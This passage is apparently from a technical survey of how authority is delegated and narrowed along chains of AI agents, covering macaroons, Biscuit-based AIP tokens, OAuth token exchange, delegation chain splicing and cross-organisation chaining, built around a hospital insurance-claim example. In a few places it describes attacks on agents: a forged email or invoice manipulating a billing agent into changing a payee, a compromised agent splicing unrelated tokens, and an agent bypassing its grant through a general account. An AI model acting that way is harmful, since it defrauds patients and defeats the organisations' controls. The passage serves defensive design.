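Suppose the hospital's agent receives a correct grant for EUR 120, ignores it and submits EUR 500 under its general account. Nobody has widened a grant, and the induction still holds. The payment goes through because the insurer's system checks only the account, not the grant.

One remedy is to include the agent's own rights in the common part, so that they can only limit what it does for the patient. Tallam (2026) gives a bank example in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. An agent that serves customer A through a bank employee can use only the rights that the customer, the employee and the agent all hold. It cannot access customer B's account, because customer B is not in the chain.

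But this works only for requests that reach the check. Zhu and Wang explicitly assume in their proofs that the agent has no credentials or path outside the gateway. The hospital would have to take the general account away from the agent and give it to the gateway, which would use it only after comparing each claim with the patient's grant. This assumption is probably the hardest of the four to meet in an existing company, where old passwords and service accounts tend to accumulate.

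Some of these rights are easy to overlook, even in a formal proof. Agents in *L3M* work on software, and each has its own branches of the code, which its stored grant does not list. A parent can pass these branches to a child. The first agent's child can therefore hold rights outside that agent's stored grant, so a theorem that bounds every descendant's rights must include these implicit rights as well as the stored grant.

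### Depth, history and fresh grants

The attenuation rule allows a recipient to get exactly what the giver held, so an agent could pass an identical grant down an endless chain. *DelegateGuard* prevents this with a counter that must fall at every hop, and a grant at zero cannot be delegated. In the reimbursement, the billing helper's grant is at zero, so the helper has to submit the claim itself. A depth limit does not restrict how many children one parent creates. A sample instruction in Sharma and Shah's paper caps that separately at three.

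A delegator's rights can also change after it has delegated. Tallam records what each delegator held at the time. If the hospital's agent gets a higher limit on 10 December, the limit on a grant it made the day before does not rise. If the agent loses the right to submit claims, the older grant still shows that right until it expires or somebody revokes it. Tallam requires every right to have an end time that no recipient can extend, so long tasks need repeated renewals, each of which leaves a trace in the log.

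Sometimes an agent needs more authority than it was given. The hospital's added fee brings the claim to EUR 135, and no component in the chain can authorise the EUR 15 above the approved EUR 120. Sharma and Shah require a new grant from an independent authority in such cases, so that the extra authority is not misrepresented as delegated by the parent. Here that authority is the patient, whose new grant starts a new chain. The new grant should also cancel the old one, or the agents would hold approval for EUR 120 and EUR 135 at once. Zhu and Wang similarly close the old version of a budget in the same step that opens the new one.

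### Three formalisations from 2026

*Bounded Agents* defines a principal chain ⟨*p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ⟩, in which *p*₀ is the human and each later principal received its authority from the one before. Along with the scope travels a delegation budget of six ceilings, which limit the following:

- the depth of delegation
- the total potential damage, or "blast radius"
- the number of irreversible effects
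- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across domains
- the computing cost

The ceilings can only fall along the chain. The paper's main theorem on delegation is that the set of resources a principal can affect never grows from one hop to the next. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and a principal can affect it only if the score does not exceed the principal's remaining damage budget. In the paper's illustrative scores, a calendar entry has 0.14 and a customer's personal record 0.72, so a principal with 0.40 left can change the calendar entry but not the record.

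The proof requires each child to inherit what its parent has already used. If the count restarted at zero, an agent with 0.40 left could create a child with a full budget and reach the customer record through it. The theorem allows the limit to stay the same at every hop, but the default setting multiplies the damage ceiling by 0.7 each time, which leaves about a third after three hops.

Tallam's composite principal is a signed history. Each entry names a principal, the set of rights *K*ᵢ it held when it delegated, the time of the delegation and how long it lasts. The acting agent's effective rights are

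*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ,

after the system has removed everything that has expired. If every step obeyed the rule *K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ, the intersection is simply the last set, *K*ₙ. Computing it anyway is useful as a second check, because it cancels the effect of any step that broke the rule.

Sharma and Shah call a delegation authority-monotone if the child's permissions and scope lie within the parent's, its budget is no larger than what the parent has left, and its authority ends no later than the parent's. These are the four conditions from the start of this section, except that the parent's remaining budget, not its original one, limits the child's. If the parent has already spent EUR 50 of its EUR 120, the child can get at most EUR 70.

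| | *Bounded Agents* | Tallam | Sharma and Shah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What travels along the chain | A scope and six ceilings | A signed history of delegations | A record with permissions, scope, budget and end time |
| How the limit arises | Common part of the giver's scope and the recipient's role | Common part of all unexpired sets in the history | Conditions that every child grant must meet |
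| Parallel children | The theorem compares each principal only with the one before it | The definitions cover rights and expiry, not shared spending | Their budgets together must fit within what the parent has left |
| Tests of delegation | 99 scenarios with 2 to 8 hops | 5,000 random chains with up to 6 hops | No measurements |

*Bounded Agents* comes with a working Python implementation. In the 99 scenarios, it allowed the 23 requests it should have and refused the other 76. Its author wrote the scenarios, and nobody has yet checked the theorems by machine.

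Tallam also built the system's decision-making component. It computed the same rights as the formal definition for all 5,000 random chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a right that the parent lacked. A decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the check itself would hardly slow an agent down. The test simulated the agent and the surrounding infrastructure, and Tallam describes it as testing, not a formal proof.

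Sharma and Shah's paper is a draft architecture. They mention an evolving implementation that tries out selected concepts, but report no results for the delegation conditions. Of the three, only theirs has an explicit rule for parallel children. The best experimental evidence for such a rule comes from Khan and from Zhu and Wang, who tested budgets but not a whole delegation system.

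## Tokens that carry authority from one component to the next

The proof that authority only narrows assumed that nobody can forge a grant or alter it in transit. Systems usually meet this condition with tokens, which can be narrowed in two main ways. The holder can add a restriction to the token and pass it on without asking anyone, or ask the authorization server to issue a new token for the next component.

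To compare the two inside one domain, suppose the hospital runs the whole chain. Its patient portal provides the patient's agent, which delegates to the hospital's agent, which in turn delegates to the billing helper. The helper submits the claim to a gateway, the only component that can use the hospital's account with the insurer. The limits are the same as in the three-hop example, falling from EUR 120 to EUR 100.

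### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose holder can narrow the authority it carries. A macaroon is a list of restrictions, called caveats, followed by a signature. The service that created it accepts a request only if every caveat holds.

The signature comes from a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value does not reveal the key. The gateway has a secret root key *K*. It gives the grant an identifier and computes

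σ₀ = H(*K*, identifier).

For each caveat *c*ᵢ, the next signature is

σᵢ = H(σᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ),

so every signature serves as the key for the one after it. The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last signature. For the patient's claim, this works as follows:

1. The gateway creates a macaroon with four caveats. The invoice must be H-2291, the action must be confirming the treatment, submitting a claim or checking its status, the amount must be at most EUR 120, and the time must be before 18:00 on 12 December. The patient's agent receives this list and σ₄.
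2. The patient's agent adds two caveats, which rule out status checks and move the end time to 12:00 on 11 December. It uses σ₄ to compute σ₅ and σ₅ to compute σ₆, and sends the longer list with σ₆ to the hospital's agent.
3. The hospital's agent adds that the only action is submitting a claim and that the amount is at most EUR 100. It sends the billing helper the list with σ₈.
4. The helper attaches the macaroon to its claim. The gateway finds *K* from the identifier, recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with σ₈. If they match, it checks the claim against all eight caveats.

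The helper cannot remove the EUR 100 caveat, because the shorter list needs the signature σ₇, and the helper has only σ₈, from which it cannot compute σ₇. To remove an earlier caveat, such as the invoice number, it would have to recompute all the later signatures from one that it never received. It could add a caveat allowing up to EUR 500, but the gateway would still apply the other two limits. In effect, the gateway allows only requests that fall within every scope in the chain.

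This protects against a component that has only the narrower macaroon. The hospital's agent still has σ₆ and can still claim up to EUR 120. If the helper obtained that older macaroon, the newer caveats would not restrict the helper.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. Suppose the hospital's agent wants the patient to confirm the claim through the hospital's login service first:

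1. The agent chooses a random key *r*. It encrypts *r* and the condition "the patient has confirmed" so that only the login service can read them.
2. It encrypts *r* a second time, using the macaroon's current signature as the key. It adds both encrypted packages as a caveat and computes the next signature.
3. The helper sends the first package to the login service. Once the patient has confirmed, the login service returns a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain of signatures starts from *r*. It can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry time a few minutes away.
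4. The helper ties the discharge to the main macaroon, for example by hashing their signatures together, and sends both to the gateway.
5. The gateway can recompute every signature in the main macaroon, so it can decrypt the second package, obtain *r* and verify the discharge.

The fourth step stops a dishonest service that receives the discharge from reusing it with another macaroon. The gateway needs no relationship with the login service, and the condition can stay hidden from it. According to Birgisson and colleagues, Adriana López-Alt proved three macaroon constructions secure. The proofs also showed that the encryption in these caveats must detect tampering as well as keep the contents secret.

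The main weakness is that verifying a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also create macaroons. If the hospital gave *K* to its records service to check the patient's grant, the service could write itself a grant for any amount. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also concede that efficiency and ease of adoption are the only real advantages macaroons have over some older certificate systems.

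Adoption has nevertheless been modest. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post from the cloud company Fly.io, shows that the verification code fits in about ten lines, but says macaroons are talked about more than they are implemented. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

### Public-key tokens and the Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit, another token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not produce one. The gateway, the records service and any other hospital system could therefore check the patient's grant without being able to forge it.

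A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks. Each block includes a fresh public key, and whoever adds the next block signs it with the matching private key. The holder receives only the newest private key, so it can add a block but cannot remove existing ones. Restrictions in the blocks are written in Datalog, a small logic language that can express combined conditions, such as allowing a tool only if the delegator belongs to a certain domain.

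UCAN, a similar format, puts each signed token inside the next. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports that a UCAN token's size grows with the square of the number of hops, whereas a Biscuit token grows by roughly the same amount with each hop.

Biscuit does not specify how to find out whose key signed a block or how to attach the token to a call between agents. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds these parts. A long-lived agent publishes its public key on its organisation's website, while a sub-agent created for one task simply uses its public key as its name. For a single hop, AIP uses an ordinary signed token, which the holder cannot narrow. For longer chains it uses Biscuit, in what Prakash calls an invocation-bound capability token, with three types of block:

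- The first block, signed by the person or system that starts the task, sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum depth.
- Each delegation block names the giver and the recipient, narrows the limits and states why the delegation is taking place. Verifiers must reject a block without a reason.
- An optional completion block records the result and the cost.

In one example, an orchestrating agent starts with every tool and a budget of $5.00. It gives a research agent the search and browsing tools and a budget of $0.50. The research agent gives a temporary sub-agent only the search tool and $0.10. The sub-agent reports that it spent $0.03, but this figure is its own claim unless another party checks it and adds a signature.

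Prakash describes the narrowing as a cryptographic guarantee, which seems slightly too strong. The signatures show that nobody has altered or removed a block, but the verifier still has to evaluate the restrictions, and Prakash's threat model assumes that it does so correctly. The budget limits each token separately, and the verifier does not track spending, so parallel helpers can overspend together unless another part of the system keeps a shared count.

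In tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks across six categories. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the categories but missed attacks that exceeded the maximum delegation depth or left out the reason for a delegation. An ordinary token has no field for depth or reason, so the comparison mainly shows that AIP includes those fields.

AIP adds little overhead. In the Python version, a token grew from 444 bytes with no delegations to 2,196 bytes with five, and verifying the longest took 0.45 milliseconds. The Rust version took 0.75 milliseconds. In a test with two live calls to a language model, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of the roughly 2.7 seconds. All of these tests ran on a single machine, and nobody had yet deployed the protocol in production.

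None of these formats helps if the receiving service does not require a token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents.

### A new token at each hop

When an authorization server does the narrowing, components can use RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange. Suppose the hospital's agent has received a token from the patient's agent and needs one for the gateway:

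1. It sends the authorization server the token it received, called the subject token, which identifies the patient.
2. It also sends an actor token, which identifies the hospital's agent.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy.
4. If the policy allows it, the server issues a new token for use at the gateway.

The new token can identify the acting party in a field called `act`. When the billing helper later makes its own exchange, the server can place the earlier `act` field inside the new one. The helper's token might then contain this:

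```
{
  "sub": "patient",
  "scope": "submit_claim",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-helper",
    "act": {
      "sub": "hospital-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "patient-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Jones and colleagues require a service deciding on access to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". So the gateway may refuse a claim because the billing helper is not allowed to submit one, but not because the request passed through the hospital's agent.

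Jones and colleagues also leave it to the server to narrow a token's authority. They suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but do not require the new token to carry less authority than the old one. A careless request can even widen access. If the hospital's agent asks for "read" and "write" at both the records service and the gateway, it asks for all four combinations, although it may need only to read records and write claims.

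Token exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` fields, so Prakash's criticism that it leaves no such record is not quite right. But the server decides whether to include these fields, and they contain neither the limits at each hop nor any signature from the agents. A service that receives the helper's token can read its EUR 100 limit but has to trust the server that this was within the hospital agent's own limit.

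In return, the server can check every delegation before it takes effect. It can apply a rule that the hospital changed five minutes ago, or refuse to issue tokens to an agent under investigation. When an agent narrows a macaroon by itself, the hospital cannot make these checks until somebody uses the macaroon.

### Transaction Tokens and the proposed chain of records

After an agent sends a request inside a hospital, the request may pass through several ordinary services. Transaction Tokens keep the original context attached to it. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes them as short-lived signed tokens that record who started a transaction, for what purpose and with which parameters. They are valid only within one domain.

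These tokens preserve context more than they narrow authority. Prakash notes that the version for agents, which adds fields for the agent and the person it acts for, has no rules for narrowing, so each service receives the same authority as its caller. This may be acceptable if the token already fixes the invoice and the amount. However, a service that only has to confirm the treatment would still receive a token that covers submitting the claim.

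The agent version is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. A separate draft from summer 2026 would let a domain exchange a Transaction Token for a grant that another domain can use.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed history. Its `delegation_chain` field accompanies `act` and contains one record per hop, newest first. Each record identifies the giver, the recipient and the time of the delegation. It can also include the scope, a more detailed policy, a short description and a reference to the user's original consent. The authorization server must sign each record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. If the hospital's agent signs its records and the receiving service checks that signature, a compromised authorization server cannot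 invent a delegation by the agent without the agent's key.

The receiving service also checks that the chain is continuous, meaning that the recipient in one record is the giver in the next. The formula for this check in the June 2026 version appears to be wrong, because it compares the older record's giver with the newer record's recipient. In the draft's two-hop example, the service would compare agent A with agent C and reject a valid chain. The text explaining the formula makes the intended check clear, so the error should be easy to fix.

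The same example shows that narrowing is hard to check by eye. Agent A gives agent B a policy that allows only the action `cart_op`, and B gives agent C one that allows only `inventory_check`. Read literally, the second policy allows an action that the first does not. Liu and colleagues recognise that comparing expressive policies may be impossible in general, and allow the receiving service to rely on the server's signature instead.

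The draft has no official standing. Four people submitted it as individuals, no IETF group has adopted it, and it expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it. Other proposals compete with it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six kinds of chain, which differ in how much of the history they disclose and whether a recipient can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes giving `act` the same meaning in several types of token. DeCock mentions one count of more than 70 drafts that individuals have proposed to the OAuth group.

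### One grant in both forms

The table follows the patient's grant through both approaches. The left column shows only what each step adds to a macaroon. The right column shows the complete new token, assuming the server uses structured fields for the invoice and the amount.

| Holder | Added to the macaroon | Token from the authorization server |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's agent | Invoice H-2291; confirm treatment, submit claim or check status; at most EUR 120; before 12 December, 18:00 | For the patient; actor: patient's agent; invoice H-2291; confirm treatment, submit claim, check status; EUR 120; expires 12 December, 18:00 |
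| Hospital's agent | Confirm treatment or submit claim; before 11 December, 12:00 | For the patient; actor: hospital's agent, earlier the patient's agent; invoice H-2291; confirm treatment, submit claim; EUR 120; expires 11 December, 12:00 |
| Billing helper | Submit claim; at most EUR 100 | For the patient; actor: billing helper, earlier the other two; invoice H-2291; submit claim; EUR 100; expires 11 December, 12:00 |

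The macaroon shows the gateway that the limit fell from EUR 120 to EUR 100, but not which agent lowered it. The server's token identifies the agents that took part, but contains only the final limit. AIP's blocks and the `delegation_chain` records can provide both the change in the limit and the agent that made it.

If the authorization server mistakenly writes EUR 1,000 into the helper's token, the gateway has no older limit to compare it with. The hospital's agent cannot make the equivalent mistake with a macaroon, because the old limits remain in force whatever it adds. But it can forget to add a restriction, and then the helper receives all the authority the agent had.

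### Tokens combined from different delegations

In February 2026, a message to the IETF's OAuth mailing list described a weakness called delegation chain splicing. The token exchange standard requires the server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong to the same delegation. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, the accompanying write-up, explains that a compromised component in the middle of a chain could combine two genuine but unrelated tokens.

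Suppose the hospital has a research agent that has only worked for other patients. A compromised agent combines this patient's token with the research agent's credential. The server checks that both are valid and issues a correctly signed token that lets the research agent act for this patient, even though nobody entitled to approve this has done so.

This problem matters even though services must not use earlier actors in access decisions. According to the write-up, organisations also use the history for other purposes, such as finding out who authorised an action or whether a human was involved. The rule also doesn't cover the research agent in this example, because it is the *current* actor, which the gateway is supposed to take into account.

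One could also read the exchange as an ordinary delegation, in which the component holding the patient's token chooses the research agent as the next actor. The fault would then lie with a server that lets any holder choose any actor, so the severity would depend heavily on the server's policy. The write-up rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the chain, but its argument is based on the text of the standard, and it reports no test against a real server.

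The proposed remedies all bind each step to the next. The standard already has an optional field, `may_act`, that names who may act for the subject, and servers could be required to enforce it. But, as one participant on the list objected, an agent often does not know at the start which sub-agents it will need.

Under another proposal, the server would accept an exchange only if the actor is the subject token's audience, meaning the party it is addressed to. The research agent could then act for the patient only after the server had issued a token addressed to the agent, and the server could apply a policy or ask the patient before issuing it. This avoids listing every agent in advance but requires an extra request.

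A third option is to sign a receipt for each step. An IETF draft on actor receipts would link these receipts into a chain. Receipts let a recipient check the earlier steps without relying only on whoever issued the latest token. None of these measures stops a compromised agent that is legitimately next in the chain, because it would pass every check.

Splicing does not work directly on tokens that the holder narrows. The signature on each new caveat depends on all the earlier caveats, so a caveat copied from another patient's macaroon fails verification. A compromised agent can still give its macaroon to an unsuitable recipient, and the gateway may not detect this, because a macaroon need not name anyone.

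### Binding a token to its holder's key

Macaroons and many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If the billing helper's token ends up in a log file, anyone who can read the log can submit the claim until the token expires. Prakash acknowledges that an AIP token alone does not prevent such reuse either.

The usual remedy is to bind the token to a private key that never leaves its holder. With DPoP, a standard for this purpose, the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the helper's public key into the token. The helper signs a proof with its private key and sends the proof with the token. The gateway verifies the proof and compares the public key with the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce the proof. With mutual TLS, the helper instead proves that it has the private key when it opens the encrypted connection.

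Liu and colleagues recommend one of these methods for every delegated token. They also require the receiving service to check that whoever presents the token is the recipient named in the newest record.

Each hop needs a new binding, because the next component has a different key. A server can easily add the binding when it issues a new token, but this doesn't happen automatically. *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* warns that if a server silently drops the binding during an exchange, the final service cannot enforce a restriction that the server had already accepted.

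Macaroons have the opposite problem. According to Madden, OAuth implementations can use `cnf`, the field that identifies a holder's key, as a caveat. But holders can only add caveats, not remove them, so a macaroon bound to the hospital's agent should stay bound to that agent even after the agent passes the macaroon to the helper. The binding therefore works best when added at the last hop.

A key also does not protect against prompt injection. If a forged invoice manipulates the billing helper, the helper still signs a valid proof with its own key.

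### Comparing the two approaches

| | Macaroons | AIP's chained tokens | Token exchange | Token exchange with `delegation_chain` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow | Any holder | Any holder, up to the maximum depth | The authorization server | The authorization server |
| Who must be online | Nobody, unless a caveat requires proof from another service | Nobody to narrow; the verifier may have to fetch a public key | The authorization server, at every hop | The authorization server, at every hop |
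| Who can forge a grant | Anyone with the root key, which every verifier needs | Anyone with the private key behind the first block | Anyone with the server's signing key | The same, but inventing a hop also takes the agent's key if verifiers check for it |
| What the verifier learns | Every restriction, but not who added it | Every restriction, agent and stated reason | The final limits, the current actor and perhaps earlier ones | The agents and times, and the limits at each hop if included |
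| Added size per hop | The text of the new caveats | About 340 to 380 bytes | One more name | 500 to 1,000 bytes |
| Time | One short hash per caveat | Less than 1 millisecond to verify five hops | A request to the server at each hop | The same, plus verifying the signatures |

Token size matters because these tokens usually travel in the header of a web request, which many systems limit to 8 kilobytes. Liu and colleagues recommend at most five hops, which would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. They also suggest sending only a reference to the full chain, but then the receiving service has to fetch the chain.

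Nobody seems to have measured the two approaches side by side. Prakash compared AIP against no authentication and against ordinary signed tokens, and lists a comparison with a real OAuth system as future work. A request to an authorization server on the same network would probably add little time to a task that already takes seconds because of a language model. The server's availability may matter more, because no agent in the hospital can delegate anything if the server fails.

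Narrowing by the holder suits an agent that creates dozens of sub-agents for a few seconds each. A hospital that wants to approve each new recipient of patient data has good reason to have the server narrow tokens instead. It can also combine the two approaches by using macaroons as OAuth access tokens, as Madden describes. The authorization server issues the macaroons, holders add caveats without contacting it, and a service that receives one checks with the server whether it is still valid. The server's response takes the added caveats into account, so if the hospital's agent has brought the end time forward to 11 December, the server reports that earlier date.

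## Passing authority from one organisation to another

In the last example, the hospital's gateway submitted the patient's claim through the hospital's own account with the insurer. The insurer receives it as a claim from the hospital and has to trust that the hospital checked the patient's limit. To check the limit itself, the insurer needs a grant that it can verify. It can't use the hospital's tokens for this, because its services accept only tokens from its own authorization server.

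### From the hospital's server to the insurer's

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, specify how a program can use a token from one domain to obtain a token in another. They combine token exchange inside the first domain with an older standard, under which an authorization server accepts a signed statement from a party it trusts. Suppose the hospital's agent already has a hospital token for the patient's claim:

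1. The agent finds the insurer's authorization server. It can read the address from information that the insurer's claims service publishes, or use one that the hospital's staff have configured.
2. It sends its token to the hospital's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the insurer's server.
3. The hospital's server checks the request against its own policy and returns a signed grant.
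4. The agent presents this grant to the insurer's authorization server.
5. The insurer's server verifies the signature with the hospital's public key, checks that the grant is addressed to it and identifies the patient. If its policy allows the request, it issues an access token of its own.
6. The agent uses the access token to submit the claim to the insurer's claims service.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing the grant to a single server. If the hospital also addressed it to the patient's bank, the insurer's server could present the grant there and obtain a token meant for the hospital's agent.

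The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could present it. The insurer can limit this risk by accepting only short-lived grants, accepting each grant only once, or requiring the agent to authenticate. In the specification's example, the grant and the access token each last 60 seconds. The hospital's server should also check that the agent is entitled to use the token it sends in step 2. Otherwise, someone who steals a token inside the hospital could also use it to get into the insurer's systems.

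All of this assumes that the insurer already has the hospital's public key and accepts the hospital as a source of grants. The specification does not create that relationship.

The specification is close to publication as a proposed standard. In August 2026, version 17 was in the queue of the RFC Editor, the office that prepares IETF documents for publication, waiting for its first editor. The IETF's page for *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) lists implementations in the open-source identity server Keycloak and from the identity companies Okta, Auth0 and Ping Identity.

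### Translating names, details and scopes

The hospital and the insurer use different patient numbers and different scopes, so their authorization servers may need to rewrite parts of the grant. Schwenkschuster and colleagues call this claims transcription. A "claim" here is a field in a token, not an insurance claim.

Transcription can replace a user's name in one domain with their name in the other, for example changing `johndoe@a.example` to `doe.john@b.example`. It can also remove details that the recipient doesn't need. In the specification's example, a bank tells a payment company that a customer has a transaction limit of $10,000, but not that they have a premium account. Transcription can also reduce scopes. If a developer only needs to read data in the other domain, the server leaves out the rights to write and administer. The server must check that the requested scopes give no more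 privilege than the original token.

For the patient's claim, the result might look like this (the values are invented):

| | Hospital's token | Signed grant | Insurer's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid at | The hospital's services | The insurer's authorization server | The insurer's claims service |
| Patient | Record 5520 | Policy 8841 | Policy 8841 |
| Medical details | Suspected wrist fracture | Removed | None |
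| Actions | Confirm treatment, submit claim | Submit claim | Create a claim |
| Invoice | H-2291 | H-2291 | H-2291 |
| Maximum | EUR 120 | EUR 120 | EUR 120 |

The specification does not define a format for the rewritten fields. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say only that both sides must agree on what the fields mean and have consistent access controls. An insurer that works with forty hospitals therefore has to agree on a format with each of them or get them all to adopt a common profile, which is a more detailed set of rules for one use of the specification.

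Transcription errors can be hard to notice. The insurer's server must refuse a grant if it cannot identify the patient. But if the hospital's table links record 5520 to the wrong policy, the server identifies the wrong person, and this check does not catch the error.

Removing a field can also widen a grant. Removing the suspected fracture reduces what the insurer learns about the patient, but removing the maximum of EUR 120 lets the hospital's agent claim more. A program that strips every field the recipient does not recognise can remove both. Structured requests avoid this problem because the server must refuse unknown fields, but the chaining specification has no equivalent rule.

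### A wider meaning for "submit claim"

Suppose the hospital's scope `submit_claim` allows an agent only to create a new claim. The insurer has a single scope, `claims.write`, for everything that hospital staff do on its claims portal. It covers creating, amending and withdrawing claims, and changing who gets the money. An administrator decides that the two scopes correspond.

1. The hospital's agent holds `submit_claim` and asks for a grant with `submit_claim`. The hospital's server compares the two and finds no increase.
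2. The insurer's server verifies the grant, looks up `submit_claim` in its table and issues a token with `claims.write`.
3. A forged email misleads the agent, which uses the token to change the payee on a claim that the patient filed a week earlier.

Every signature in this sequence is valid, and both servers followed their own rules. The fault lies in the table. Let *M*ₐ(*s*) be the set of actions that scope *s* permits at the hospital, *M*ᵦ the same for the insurer's scopes, and *f* the translation from one to the other. The translation preserves authority only if

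*M*ᵦ(*f*(*s*)) ⊆ *M*ₐ(*s*) for every scope *s*.

Here *M*ₐ contains one action and *M*ᵦ contains four. Neither server could have detected this difference alone, because the hospital's server has no information about what `claims.write` permits, and the insurer's server has none about what the hospital means by `submit_claim`.

The insurer could fix the problem by defining a narrower scope, such as `claims.create`. If that is too much work, its claims service could keep the broad scope but also enforce the invoice, maximum and beneficiary in the patient's grant, which would block the change of payee. Either way, somebody has to recheck the table whenever a scope changes. If the insurer later extends `claims.write` to include approving small claims, every hospital agent with that scope gains the right to approve them, even though nobody has edited the table.

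Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, proposes a common language for such limits, with shared vocabularies and fixed rules for comparing values, so that independent organisations reach the same decision about the same grant. In one scenario, an insurer's agent negotiates settlements. It may agree to any sum within a certain range and must refer anything else to a claims adjuster. Existing systems can prove to another company that the agent belongs to the insurer, but this proof does not include the agent's negotiating range. Madhira therefore argues that limits should travel with the agent and not exist only in the receiver's configuration.

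Some limits would remain hard to enforce even in a common language. Madhira describes an agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 each and $50,000 a week in total. If it buys from thirty suppliers, each can check the size of its own orders, but none can see the weekly total. The suppliers would need to share a running total, or the buyer would have to divide the budget among them, as with the parallel sub-agents described earlier.

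In *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft by Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Nick Steele of OpenAI and others, the platform that hosts an agent signs a statement identifying it, and the receiving organisation decides under its own policy what the agent may do, so no scopes need translating. This is simpler to run because an administrator has to approve the platform only once. However, the draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so the patient's EUR 120 would need another way to reach the insurer.

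### Adding a third organisation

The company that runs the patient's agent is also a domain, so a typical claim crosses two borders, from the company to the hospital and from the hospital to the insurer. Under the chaining specification, the same exchange takes place at each border. The company's server signs a grant for the hospital, and the hospital's server later signs a new one for the insurer.

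Bing Liu (2026), in *IETF Last Call Review of draft-ietf-oauth-identity-chaining-11*, judged version 11 "not ready", mainly because it described an exchange between two domains and assumed that longer chains would work the same way. Liu asked whether, in a chain from A to B to C, C has to confirm what A asserted, what B asserted, or both. Liu also warned that the meaning of a grant could shift as servers rewrite it several times.

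Version 17 still works by repetition, so C verifies B's signature. B may include information about what A approved, but does not have to. The insurer therefore sees the hospital's signature, but may see nothing from the company through which the patient set the limit. If the hospital's server writes EUR 1,200 instead of EUR 120, the insurer cannot tell. This seems to be the specification's most important limitation for long chains, although a profile could require more evidence.

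Hallam-Baker (2026), in *IETF Last Call Review of draft-ietf-oauth-identity-chaining-15*, raised the privacy concern that the specification did not address anonymous access. Universities already use similar technology to give students anonymous access to resources on other campuses, and Hallam-Baker expected this to be one of the main uses of chaining. Version 17 of the draft advises servers to send as little personal data as possible. It also requires the receiving server to refuse anyone it cannot identify, so anonymous access would presumably need a pseudonym that both domains recognise.

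Hallam-Baker also asked whether chains need a maximum length or a ban on loops. Loops are sometimes necessary. For example, one organisation may hold a record while another has a veto over its release, so the request has to go out and come back.

### Organisations with no operator in common

Now suppose the patient breaks a wrist on holiday and a foreign clinic sends the claim. The insurer has never dealt with the clinic, and the two have no shared identity provider and have never exchanged keys. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) lists what a solution for such cases would have to provide, but does not propose one. The draft originally had nine requirements, and a later version added a tenth. Reece submitted it as an individual, so it has no official standing.

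*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two proposals with the original nine. PEDIGREE is a chain of signed delegations, each narrower than the last. The EMILIA Protocol provides signed evidence that a named person, or several people together, approved a particular action. Rampalli also wrote PEDIGREE, and EMILIA's author reviewed the EMILIA column, so these are informed self-assessments rather than independent tests.

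| Requirement | For the clinic's claim | PEDIGREE | EMILIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrowing | The insurer can verify from the grant itself that no hop exceeded the one before | Met if all earlier tokens travel with the request | Outside its purpose |
| 2. No special agreement | The insurer can verify the clinic's authority without a prior arrangement between them | Met only with a general way to establish trust in keys | Met for minor actions, open for serious ones between strangers |
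| 3. No call back | The insurer can decide without contacting the origin during the request | Met if the evidence travels with the request | Met |
| 4. Proof of possession | A stolen grant is useless without its holder's key | Left to the connection | Not addressed |
| 5. Same principal | No agent on the way can replace the patient with somebody else | Detects a replacement | Identifies who approved the action |
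| 6. Two checks | The agent's authority and the patient's own entitlement must both allow the claim | Supported, with entitlements from the insurer | Supported, with entitlements from the insurer |
| 7. Revocation | The insurer can verify cancellations offline and refuse if its information is too old | Short lifetimes help, but the rule on old information is missing | Old evidence never authorises an action |
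| 8. Records | Each party's records resist tampering and fit together | Signed hops | Linked, signed evidence |
| 9. Existing formats | The system works with common identity and message formats | Met | Met |

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Reece separates obtaining a key from knowing whose key it is. The clinic can publish its key where anybody can find it, but a fraudster can publish a key under a similar name. Somebody has to match the key to the real clinic at first contact. Domain names and public logs make a false match less likely, but cannot rule it out. After first contact, the clinic can sign each new key with the previous one, so the insurer takes this risk only once per organisation.

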